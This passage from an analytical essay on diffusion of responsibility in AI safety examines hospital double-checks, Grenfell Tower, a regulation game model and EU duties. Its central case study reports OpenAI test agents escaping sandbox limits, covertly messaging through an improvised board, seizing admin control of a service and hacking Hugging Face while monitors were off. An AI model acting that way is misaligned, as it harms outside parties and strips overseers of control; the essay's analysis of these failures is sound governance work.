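The required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. The estimate was an 11% reduction in the odds of an error, but the data were compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. Only 36 of the required checks were independent, so the study also provides very little evidence about whether independent checks work.

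When a double check was optional, nurses did one for about a quarter of the doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. They may have paid more attention because they had a reason to want the check. More careful nurses may also have been more likely to ask for one, in which case the check itself accounts for less of the difference.

Reviews of the wider research are similarly inconclusive. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, looked for studies from any hospital setting. Only three of the studies they reviewed were of good quality, according to *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). One found a significant association between double checking and fewer errors, one found no such association, and one reported only how often nurses followed the double-checking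 policy. Koyama and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient, partly because most of the comparative studies didn't establish whether the second check was independent. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* accepts that good studies are lacking, but argues that hospitals should keep using independent checks selectively.

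McMullan and colleagues (2023) reviewed evidence from high-risk industries outside medicine in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*. The small body of evidence they found did not show that two people detect errors better than one.

Double-checking can take a lot of time even when it reduces errors. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison in which double-checking lowered the error rate from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medicines. Westbrook and colleagues timed the average double check at 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Together, these figures imply about 120 hours of checking for each error prevented. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different hospitals and probably from different definitions of an error. That much checking could still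 be worthwhile for a drug that kills at the wrong dose, but not for every routine tablet.

Nurses also skip checks for reasons other than relying on each other. Zhao and colleagues found that these include interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of an available second nurse and the belief that a check is unnecessary. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards where two nurses had to sign for each medicine, describes the resulting primed checks as "performative at best". One nurse relied on an earlier result rather than on a colleague, seeing no need to repeat the whole process for an unchanged dose because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The research also identifies diffusion of responsibility between the two checkers and junior nurses' reluctance to question senior ones as possible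 causes, but nobody has measured how much of the problem diffusion of responsibility explains in the way that Manzey's group could in the laboratory.

### From individuals to institutions

The hospital evidence is the most useful for AI governance because it shows how people carry out a written duty. When nurses were required to double-check, a second nurse reliably came to the bedside, but the check was hardly ever independent. A company that requires a second team to sign off on a safety report could likewise get a signature without an independent check, especially if that team is short of time and the rule doesn't say what the team must do before signing.

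Most of the later layers around a frontier model also make informed checks, because they start from the developer's own material. The laboratory results suggest this is riskiest when the reviewer is busy and the developer's previous reports have held up. They also suggest that people check more carefully when someone will later tell them what they personally missed. An institution could arrange this by tracing each serious failure back through every layer that approved the system.

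The size of the effects doesn't carry over to AI governance. Most participants were students who worked for an hour or two, usually with strangers, on tasks where a mistake hurt nobody. A 25% drop in the failures they found is weak evidence of how much less a regulator will do because a company has its own safety team.

The mechanism may also differ. A regulator's effort depends heavily on its legal mandate, budget and staff, which other people set long before any particular model arrives. Suppose a legislature gives a regulator only ten inspectors because it expects companies to test their own models. The inspectors might work as hard as they could, and an experimenter timing them would find no loafing, even though the legislature's decision had reduced the amount of checking.

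Institutions can also do things that the experimenters deliberately prevented. Darley and Latané's students couldn't ask who was going for help, whereas a deployer can ask a developer which tests it ran and put the answer in a contract. The contract can make that answer enforceable, and a clear record of who promised what makes it easier to attribute a failure. But a contract that moves the cost of a failure to the supplier also gives the deployer less reason to look for one. Lawyers who worry that written warnings will be used against their company in court may also advise staff to write fewer of them.

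Finally, partners in the laboratory did identical work, such as searching the same image for the same letter. People tend to loaf more when their work duplicates someone else's, so an outside evaluator who runs a test that nobody else runs should have less reason to hold back. When layers have different tasks, the greater danger is that each assumes a particular test is another's job, which couldn't happen in these experiments.

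## Inside the developer: how warnings stall between staff, leadership and the board

An engineer who notices something wrong with a model can rarely stop a project alone, so the warning has to reach someone who can. Anyone along the way may soften it or decide it isn't worth passing on. OpenAI's 2026 Hugging Face incident is a useful case because the company has published a timeline of what its staff noticed and did next.

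### Who hears a warning

At OpenAI, a warning can come from a researcher or a monitoring tool. On-call staff investigate the tool's alerts, then advise on whether to stop anything. The leaders responsible for incident response, including Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, rank above them. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The New York Times, employees say that Stuckey and the company's president, Greg Brockman, make most day-to-day security decisions and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, isn't deeply involved.

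The Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee are further from the daily work. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The foundation says the committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told The Associated Press that it deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues" (Fortune, 2025).

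The committee has also used its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, cites court testimony in which Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said its requests for more information before a final review had caused other delays, and he reported no pushback from the company.

Those interventions seem to have concerned models on their way to release. The model behind most of the Hugging Face incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no release decision would have brought it before the committee. The directors would have learned about it only if they asked about internal testing or somebody told them. They all serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff to help with oversight.

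### Eight weeks of warnings

In May 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents worked in sandboxes, computer environments meant to isolate them from other systems. Many of them weren't supposed to reach the internet or communicate with each other. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw instances of forbidden internet access. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say whether the team told anyone else.

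A month later, on 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that the agents were using an internal software service as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

This advice is easier to understand because the evaluation was meant to measure how well the models could hack, so a responder who traced a hacking alert to it already had an innocent explanation. The message board should have been harder to explain away, because agents working on separate tests had no legitimate reason to communicate. Eventually, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

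Late on 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the software service. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that the agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. On 6 July, OpenAI reported one of these weaknesses to the software's developer. Rebuilding the service also unintentionally wiped the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

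The cybersecurity evaluations restarted on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet by the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know this was happening.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert, about unusual activity on its internal systems. While investigating on 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of them after the attack, and that its own investigation had found traces of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI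 then realised, 55 days after the internal team first saw the message board, that its agents were probably the attackers.

OpenAI did not find and shut down the last running copy of the models involved until 29 July. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) treat the 64 days from 26 May to 29 July as a series of operational failures. They argue that investigators should start with management's decisions, because talk of "rogue" agents makes it look as if nobody could have controlled the outcome.

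They are right that the agents' skill doesn't explain why people let the evaluation continue in June and restarted it in July. But they go further than the evidence when they describe the first warning signs as "ignored" and the June alert as "overridden". The team in May may have told somebody, and the June responders investigated before giving their advice.

### Did anyone rely on another layer?

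OpenAI's staff clearly had chances to act. The three-part test also depends on whether they held back because they expected someone else to act, and there is little public evidence about that.

| Who | Chance to act | Published evidence that they relied on someone else |
|---|---|---|
| The team that saw the message board in May | Could have raised an alarm, but may not have had the power to stop the work | None |
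| On-call staff on 27 June | Could have advised stopping the evaluation | None |
| Leaders of the response on 5–7 July | Could have delayed the restart, but did not know about the message board | None |
| The board's committee | Could have intervened if it had known | None, and no public sign that anyone had told it |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's technical report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. This leaves the second and third parts of the test unanswered. For instance, the report includes the advice of 27 June but not the reasons for it.

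OpenAI also let outsiders investigate, but they mainly studied the agents. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days in total at OpenAI on behalf of two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so it began a month after the first observation. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues point out that it also did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation had worked.

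Reliance could still have played a part. The team in May might have assumed that the security staff already knew about the message board. In June, the on-call staff only "advised", so the final decision may have belonged to someone else. If it belonged to the researchers running the evaluation, they might have taken the advice as security clearance, while the on-call staff assumed that the researchers understood what their own agents were doing. Each group would then have treated the other's approval as a fuller check than it was, repeating the law firm's mistake.

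A third possibility concerns the boundary between security and alignment (the work of making models pursue the goals people intend). OpenAI acknowledges that the behaviour of AI agents doesn't always fit the traditional categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising such behaviour can take several specialist teams. In July, the security team repaired the damaged service. Working out why agents on separate tasks had been cooperating was more naturally a job for alignment researchers, who may not have known there was anything to explain. The security team would meet the test only if it had thought of that question and left it to them. If it never thought of the question, the problem was that no team was responsible for it.

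WIRED asked OpenAI why the employees who knew about the message board apparently hadn't told Stuckey and other executives. A spokesperson replied that, in hindsight, the company could have responded earlier. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its processes shaped the response, and it plans to clarify who has the right to pause or end such work.

The best-documented reliance in the case was on a technical control, the sandboxes that OpenAI counted on to contain the agents. OpenAI ran the evaluations with some of its usual safeguards switched off to show the models' full abilities. It also didn't run its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, because it had focused them on its coding work rather than on research.

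OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, since the company improved some of its monitoring tools using what it learned from the incident. The evaluators meet the three-part test only if they went without monitoring because they expected an infrastructure team to keep the sandboxes secure. OpenAI doesn't describe how they made that choice.

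### A warning that reached the executives

At least one warning seems to have reached OpenAI's leadership. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the attack, expressing concern that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security protocols.

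OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns (杨 also summarises this reply). Pusateri added that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development.

The New York Times saw the messages, which makes this stronger evidence than a recollection, but it only summarised the reply and didn't name the executives. They might have told the employees elsewhere why they thought the existing safeguards were good enough. But if the summary is fair, the executives understood the concern, had the authority to act on it and chose speed. Nothing in their reported answer suggests they were relying on another layer to catch the problem. This is closer to knowing neglect under commercial pressure than to structural complacency, and clearer responsibilities would not have changed it, because the warning had already reached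 people who could act.

In the emails, the employees asked for better monitoring of models under test, which by OpenAI's account would have caught the agents earlier.

An answer like this can also discourage the next warning, because employees who learn that a release date outweighs a concern about monitoring have less reason to report an odd message board. This remains a guess, since it is unknown whether the team in May or the on-call staff in June had heard about the emails. Still, a decision at the top may lead staff to keep quiet even when nobody tells them to.

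### Drift instead of reliance

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for failures like this one. It argues that frontier developers are drifting towards disaster through the ordinary workings of large organisations, even when their staff are competent and sincere. It draws four mechanisms from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. The paper uses the Hugging Face incident only as evidence of what agents can do, but each mechanism can be compared with what OpenAI's staff did.

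The first is production pressure, which gradually shifts the burden of proof. Before *Challenger*, NASA's launch schedule had slipped several times, and engineers who wanted to wait for warmer weather had to prove that the launch was unsafe. The executives' reply to the emails is direct evidence of similar pressure at OpenAI. The June advice that stopping the evaluation was "not required" may also be a sign of it, since it treats carrying on as the default. The restart on 7 July may be another, since it came two days after the responders discovered the compromise, although they had at least fixed the weaknesses they knew about.

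False assurance from prior success means treating the absence of a disaster as proof of safety. Each shuttle that came back with eroded seals made the next launch easier to approve. By 27 June, OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages for over six weeks without any harm that the company had noticed. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME that "related incidents have been happening for a while." Staff who had seen several such incidents end harmlessly could easily have judged another one routine. This explanation fits the June decision well, but no published evidence shows what the on-call staff knew about earlier incidents.

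Structural secrecy, a concept the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed in her study of *Challenger*, best describes how warnings stall inside a developer. It means that an organisation's division of labour and reporting lines keep information from the people who need it, without anyone deliberately hiding it. At Three Mile Island, operators had become used to handling small faults informally, so what they knew never reached people with the authority to act on it.

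At OpenAI, the team in May and the responders in June knew about the message board, but the leaders of the July response did not. According to WIRED, Stuckey wrote afterwards that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". The June responders presumably worked for some of those same leaders, so the information may have been lost inside a single chain of command. The leaders therefore saw a compromised piece of software, when the earlier observations would have shown them that agents had been getting around their restrictions for six weeks.

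Barkett and colleagues' fourth mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight, where a regulator comes to trust the industry it is supposed to check. Boeing's own employees, for example, did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Barkett and colleagues consider this mechanism the most advanced of the four in AI, because developers write, run and enforce their own safety tests. But it fits the board's committee poorly, because the committee's current powers date only from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 and had little time to erode. The committee's problem in this case was more likely that nobody told it about the earlier warnings.

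Most of this account offers explanations other than structural complacency. An engineer who has come to believe that eroded seals are safe isn't leaving the problem to anyone else, and neither is an executive who never hears about a message board. The FAA is the exception, and its case comes close to meeting all three parts of the test. Decades of successful cooperation had led the regulator to trust Boeing instead of verifying independently, so it did less because it expected the manufacturer to do the checking.

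Barkett and colleagues chose the three historical cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and all three ended in disaster. As the researchers acknowledge, the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to failure. Many organisations probably face tight schedules and poor internal communication for years without an accident. The four mechanisms are also broad enough to match some part of almost any corporate failure. Even so, the emails and the leaders' ignorance of the message board support production pressure and structural secrecy better than any published evidence supports structural complacency.

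We could tell the explanations apart if we could replay the events with one change. Suppose someone had told the leaders on 5 July about the earlier observations. They would have delayed the restart if structural secrecy was the main problem, but gone ahead anyway if it was production pressure. Or suppose someone had told the team in May that nobody else was dealing with the message board. The team would have pressed harder for action if it had been relying on colleagues, but done nothing more if it thought the board was harmless.

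### When speaking up is risky

People may also keep a warning to themselves because they fear the consequences of sharing it. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It later told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information. It didn't publish the details or link the dismissals to METR or the incident.

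The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, give a different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory body. They deny leaking a story about OpenAI's next model to the press, and say they don't believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. The three researchers argue that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was working out its policies as it went along.

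Balesni had been trying to get companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning easy to monitor, and says managers knew about this work. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and IT had failed to remove it when she asked. She says she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

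Both sides could be partly right, since employees can break a rule their employer never made clear. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues call it "telling" that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes, but neither side's account establishes that it fired them for doing so.

Whoever is right, if employees believe they could lose their jobs for working closely with an outside evaluator, speaking up becomes riskier. In the volunteer's dilemma, that added risk can be enough to silence even a lone witness. Korbak and colleagues say the people they used to work with are already afraid to speak, but they have an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey of the staff who remain.

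These dismissals came too late to explain what happened in May and June, but an earlier one may have influenced staff. In Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes sending the board a memo about security. By his account, the directors pressed management about it, management was unhappy that he had shared it, and human resources gave him an official warning. He says that when OpenAI dismissed him months later, it told him the memo was a major reason.

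If that is accurate, the memo did what a warning should, because it reached the board and led directors to ask questions, but the person who sent it suffered for it. Someone who remembers that example might keep quiet about a message board while fully expecting that no one else will report it. That silence would look like structural complacency from outside, but the remedy would be to protect the person who speaks up.

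### Similar incidents and missing records

Models from developers other than OpenAI have also attacked outside systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the following weeks that their models had hacked real-world systems during pre-release testing. Not For Private Gain attributes both companies' incidents to models accidentally left in an unsandboxed environment.

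Anthropic's case is a useful comparison because one person getting a setting wrong can cause an accident of this kind, without a long drift or an ignored warning. The accident would involve reliance between safety layers if the people running the test had not checked the sandbox because they thought the people who set it up had. Neither Axios nor Not For Private Gain mentions an earlier warning from Anthropic's staff. The comparison therefore suggests that containment can fail at more than one developer, but it does not show that warnings stall at more than one.

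Investigators may learn more about OpenAI. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, and WIRED reports that attorneys general from 15 states asked the company to preserve its evidence. The most useful documents would be the team's messages from late May, the on-call notes from 27 June and any approval for the restart on 7 July. If someone wrote "security already has this", that would be good evidence of reliance, especially if they then dropped the matter. "We see this all the time" would point to normalization of deviance instead.

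Such records may not exist, because people often settle these questions in conversation or move on to other work. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies formally document safety objections, answer them in writing and escalate them outside the management chain that is under pressure to deliver. At OpenAI, that would have given the leaders in July a better chance of learning about the message board. It would also have left a dated account of why each group thought it was safe to continue.

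## Model makers and deployers: who is expected to make a product safe

The developer keeps records like these internal. A company that builds a product on the model has to use what the developer chose to tell it to decide how much testing to do. The developer also has to decide how much to test, without knowing what most of those products will be.

### What each party cannot see

In Fast Company's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, the computer scientist Benjamin Laufer describes a company that makes software to summarise doctors' clinical notes. The company builds on a general-purpose model trained by a large developer, which has already chosen the training methods, general tests, safeguards and documentation. The software company adapts the model for clinics, validates the summaries, decides when a person must review them and monitors errors. Hospitals buy the product,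 and doctors rely on it.

The developer can't anticipate every clinical use, so it may never test whether a summary leaves out a drug allergy. The software company knows that allergies matter, but it can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the model. Testing the finished product helps, but it can miss rare errors. If the model drops an allergy from one note in 10,000, a trial on 1,000 notes has about a 90% chance of finding nothing, yet a service that handles a million notes would make about 100 such errors.

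*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation that uses a system may not know about risks from earlier in the supply chain. Suppliers may keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise it has created a risk, or the risk may come from combining several suppliers' technologies and appear only once somebody uses the combined system. More disclosure would solve only the first problem.

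How much each side can do also depends on how the model reaches the deployer. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) distinguishes systems that a company builds in-house, systems built for a customer, and systems that rely on another company's API, which lets software send requests to a model on someone else's servers. A developer that offers its model through an API can change the model or cut off a customer. If it publishes the model's weights instead, deployers can examine and modify the model, but the developer can't recall it. A developer that has published its weights therefore has a much better excuse for not controlling what customers do.

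Both sides also have commercial reasons to place responsibility elsewhere. *AI Governance Roundtable #1* (Norhashim) summarises a discussion in Singapore among people from industry, government and academia. Developers wanted to sell their models without much liability for what deployers did with them, and deployers wanted to avoid liability for things they couldn't control. The participants debated whether a developer is more like a supplier of raw materials, who is responsible for their general quality, or a maker of components, who should be responsible for more because its design choices shape the final product.

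Contracts can settle some of this. Banks are directly liable for failures and biases in their AI systems, and Norhashim reports that this has led them to negotiate specific terms with developers. A small company may have to accept a model "as is" or go without it. If someone who decides about testing has read that term, they at least know that the company has no promise from the developer to rely on.

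### What engineers said about their own part

People in the chain do seem to think this way, although the most detailed evidence predates ChatGPT. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, drawn from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. They recruited participants through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid services and referrals, and all but one of the participants were men. They analysed the interviews for recurring themes, so their results show how people reasoned but not how common each view is.

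Participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but usually thought someone outside their own team should prevent it. One academic had devised a general method for optimising models and saw no danger in it beyond the potential for abuse common to all machine learning. An engineer who built machine-translation demonstrations from existing components would not take full responsibility for the framework he had used, and said the final responsibility was on "the client's side". A technical lead at a virtual-reality company was much closer to the users, who worked in the defence industry, but he was glad that programme managers dealt with them because it let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

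The translation engineer comes closest to meeting the three-part test. He could presumably have checked his demonstrations for bias, he expected any engineer who built on them to know about the problem, and he didn't consider the check his job. But he also thought people cared mainly about the speed and accuracy figures, so he might have skipped the check even without later engineers to rely on. Other participants gave reasons unrelated to other layers. One had no working time set aside for responsible AI, and another said the company was too focused on growth.

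Some participants did take responsibility for what happened further down the chain. One company cancelled a contract after the press widely reported that a customer had used its software unethically. Another company had a client that wanted to track garment workers' movements. An engineer watched the client's videos, saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and worried that the system would penalise them for resting. Her team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. At least in these cases, bad publicity and the sight of the people affected seem to have led people to take responsibility they would usually leave to others.

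Newer work supports the same picture. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still cites Widder and Nafus for the point that modular development can spread responsibility so thinly that people ignore harms elsewhere in the chain. Nguyen and colleagues, whose interviews are much more recent, list the relationships between providers, deployers and users among the places where accountability breaks down. Neither study measures whether a team tests less when it has a supplier or a customer to rely on.

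### Grenfell Tower

A public inquiry can get closer to an answer because it can demand documents and question witnesses about a single project. In June 2017, a fire killed 72 people in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London. It spread up the outside of the building through combustible cladding that contractors had added during a recent refurbishment. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report (2024) found that everyone involved in choosing materials for the outside wall thought someone else was responsible for the safety of those materials.

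The architect, Studio E, failed to recognise that the cladding was dangerous. Exova, the fire-safety consultant, wrote in a draft strategy that the refurbishment would not make fire more likely to spread over the outside, but added that a later version would confirm this. Exova never produced that version, and neither the architect nor the client made sure it did. Rydon, the main contractor, didn't ensure that the firms working on the design understood their different responsibilities. Harley, the cladding subcontractor, paid too little attention to fire safety, apparently because it thought that others on the project, and ultimately the council's building inspectors, would make sure the design was safe, but the inspectors failed to do so.

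Harley comes closer to meeting the three-part test than anyone at OpenAI does on the published evidence. Harley could have acted, because a competent cladding contractor would have asked more questions about the materials. It seems to have expected others to catch any problem, and it asked too few questions itself. There is some doubt about the second part, Harley's expectation, because the Inquiry had to infer it years after the decisions.

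Exova's unfinished draft also has a close equivalent in AI. A developer may report good results on general tests in its documentation and advise deployers to run their own tests for each use. If a deployer remembers the results and forgets the advice, nobody runs the tests that the developer left to the deployer.

The comparison has several limits. The contractors could have found out that the panels were combustible, but a deployer may be unable to find a flaw in a model even if it tries. The contractors were also working on one building and could have asked each other who was checking the wall, while a model developer may have thousands of customers it never speaks to. Building regulations already set requirements for external walls, but the Inquiry found that the firms didn't properly understand them, so naming one firm as responsible wouldn't have been enough if that firm was incompetent.

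Dishonesty was another cause. The Inquiry found that manufacturers of the cladding and insulation had misled customers about how the products behaved in a fire. A contractor who trusts a false test result has been misinformed, which is a different problem from leaving the testing to someone else.

Investigators of an AI failure might also find it harder to establish who relied on whom. The Inquiry had drawings, contracts and emails. But according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, AI supply chains have few common standards and little robust record-keeping, which creates a "nobody's fault" environment where each company can plausibly blame another.

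### How a weak safety rule can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a game-theoretic model to show how making the deployer legally responsible for the finished product could make that product less safe. The deployer seems an obvious choice because it knows the most about how people will use the product. In a column, Laufer compares this approach to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers, who might then relax their own quality controls.

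The game has two firms, a model maker and a deployer, and a regulator that sets the rules in advance. In its simplest version, safety is a single number and the game proceeds as follows:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the maker's model, for the finished product, or for both.
2. The firms agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The maker brings the model to a safety level m, at a cost of m².
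4. The deployer raises the finished product to a level s, at a cost of (s − m)².
5. The product earns revenue equal to s. If either firm has pulled out, neither earns anything.

Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Suppose the firms split the revenue equally. The maker's profit is then s/2 − m², and the deployer's is s/2 − (s − m)². With no regulation, each firm adds safety until a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue, which happens when it has added 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.50, and each firm makes a profit of 0.1875.

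Now suppose the regulator requires finished products to reach 0.40, a level the product already exceeds. The maker can now contribute nothing and leave the deployer to supply the whole 0.40. The deployer spends 0.16 and receives 0.20, so it still makes a small profit and stays in the market. The maker also receives 0.20 without doing any work, which is more than its earlier profit of 0.1875. Safety therefore falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

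Without the rule, this strategy would have failed, because the deployer would have added only 0.25 to an unsafe model, leaving the maker with revenue of 0.125. The rule guarantees that the deployer will make up the difference. It also wastes money, since the firms' combined spending on safety rises from 0.125 to 0.16 while the product gets worse.

The same formulas give the results of other rules:

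| Rule | Maker contributes | Deployer adds | Final safety | Maker's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Product must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Product must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Model must reach 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Model must reach 0.50 and product 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

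In this example, a rule for the deployer alone makes the product less safe only if it sets the minimum between 0.375 and 0.50. Below 0.375, the maker earns more by carrying on as before. At 0.50 or above, the product can't end up less safe than without the rule, unless the minimum is so high that the firms abandon the product. A strong rule for the deployer alone raises safety, but it lets the maker take nearly all the profit.

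Regulating both firms can leave everyone better off. Each firm would gain if both did more, but neither can trust the other to follow through. Once the maker has invested, the deployer does best by adding its usual 0.25, whatever it promised. A binding minimum for both makes such promises enforceable, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

Backfiring doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the simplest version of the game, for any revenue split that gives both firms a share, some weak rule for the deployer backfires. The larger the maker's share, the wider the range of rules that backfire. In a revised version of the paper, where firms also invest in performance, Laufer and colleagues show that backfiring is possible whenever the market would reward some investment in both safety and performance. It can happen even when both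 firms are regulated, if most of the burden falls on the deployer, but not when only the maker is regulated. A weak rule also can't reduce safety spending if the firms would have spent nothing on safety without it.

The maker in this game meets the three-part test by design. It could make its model safer, knows that the law will force the deployer to act, and does less for that reason. The game doesn't show whether real developers behave this way, and Laufer writes in the column that it doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

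The game's least realistic assumption is probably that the deployer can replace whatever safety the maker leaves out. The clinical software company can add human review, but it can't repair a hidden vulnerability in the base model. If the legal standard covered that vulnerability, the company would have to demand a better model or leave the market, so the maker would lose money by cutting back on safety. If the standard covered only what the company could see, the product might pass and still be more dangerous than its score indicated. The game also assumes that deployers never make a model less safe, although Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that adapting a model for better performance can weaken its safeguards.

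The number of customers matters too. In one of the paper's examples, the rule still backfires when a maker supplies three deployers, but all three must meet the same minimum. A rule that covers only hospitals gives a developer much less reason to cut its safety work if its model goes into thousands of products.

### Where experts place the responsibility

The 272 experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put most of the responsibility at the top of the chain. They took part in a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers in between. The study ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three rounds. They rated each actor's responsibility and its vulnerability to the risks, both on five-point scales.

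Developers and governance bodies received median responsibility ratings of 4 to 5. Members of the public affected by AI received 2 to 3 for most risks, although they were rated among the most vulnerable, at 4 to 5. One expert wrote, "I cannot overstate how much more responsible the 'upstream' actors are", and compared developers to social media platforms, which are better placed to limit misinformation than the individuals who share it.

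The experts placed deployers somewhere in the middle. They agreed most about who was primarily responsible and least about who was moderately responsible, so a software company deploying a model will find less agreement about how much testing the field expects of it than a developer would.

The ratings also don't show how to divide the work. Experts rated each actor separately, so they could give everyone a 5. The researchers defined responsibility as a combination of an actor's obligation to act, its ability to act and its part in causing the harm. A middling score for deployers might mean that they ought to do a moderate amount, or that they ought to do a great deal but lack the means. They would clearly meet the first part of the test only if the score meant that they ought to do a moderate amount.

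Saeri and colleagues recommend that developers and governance bodies keep primary responsibility, and that other actors add to the protection they provide rather than replace it. This resembles the arrangement that works best in the game, where both firms have a binding minimum. But the panel was made up of AI risk specialists, some of them self-nominated, and 79% came from Europe or North America. The researchers also note that disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, so more data wouldn't necessarily resolve them.

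### How the EU divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act places different duties on model makers and deployers, and these duties start on different dates. In the Act, a "provider" is a company that puts a model or an AI system on the market under its own name, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses a system in its work. A company that builds recruitment software on someone else's model is therefore a provider, and the employer who uses the software is a deployer.

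| Party | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform companies that build on it. For the most capable models, also assess and reduce large-scale risks | Since August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission since 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, ensure accuracy, allow for human oversight and show that the system meets the rules | From 2 December 2027 for most listed uses |
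| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system and monitor how it works | From 2 December 2027 for most listed uses |

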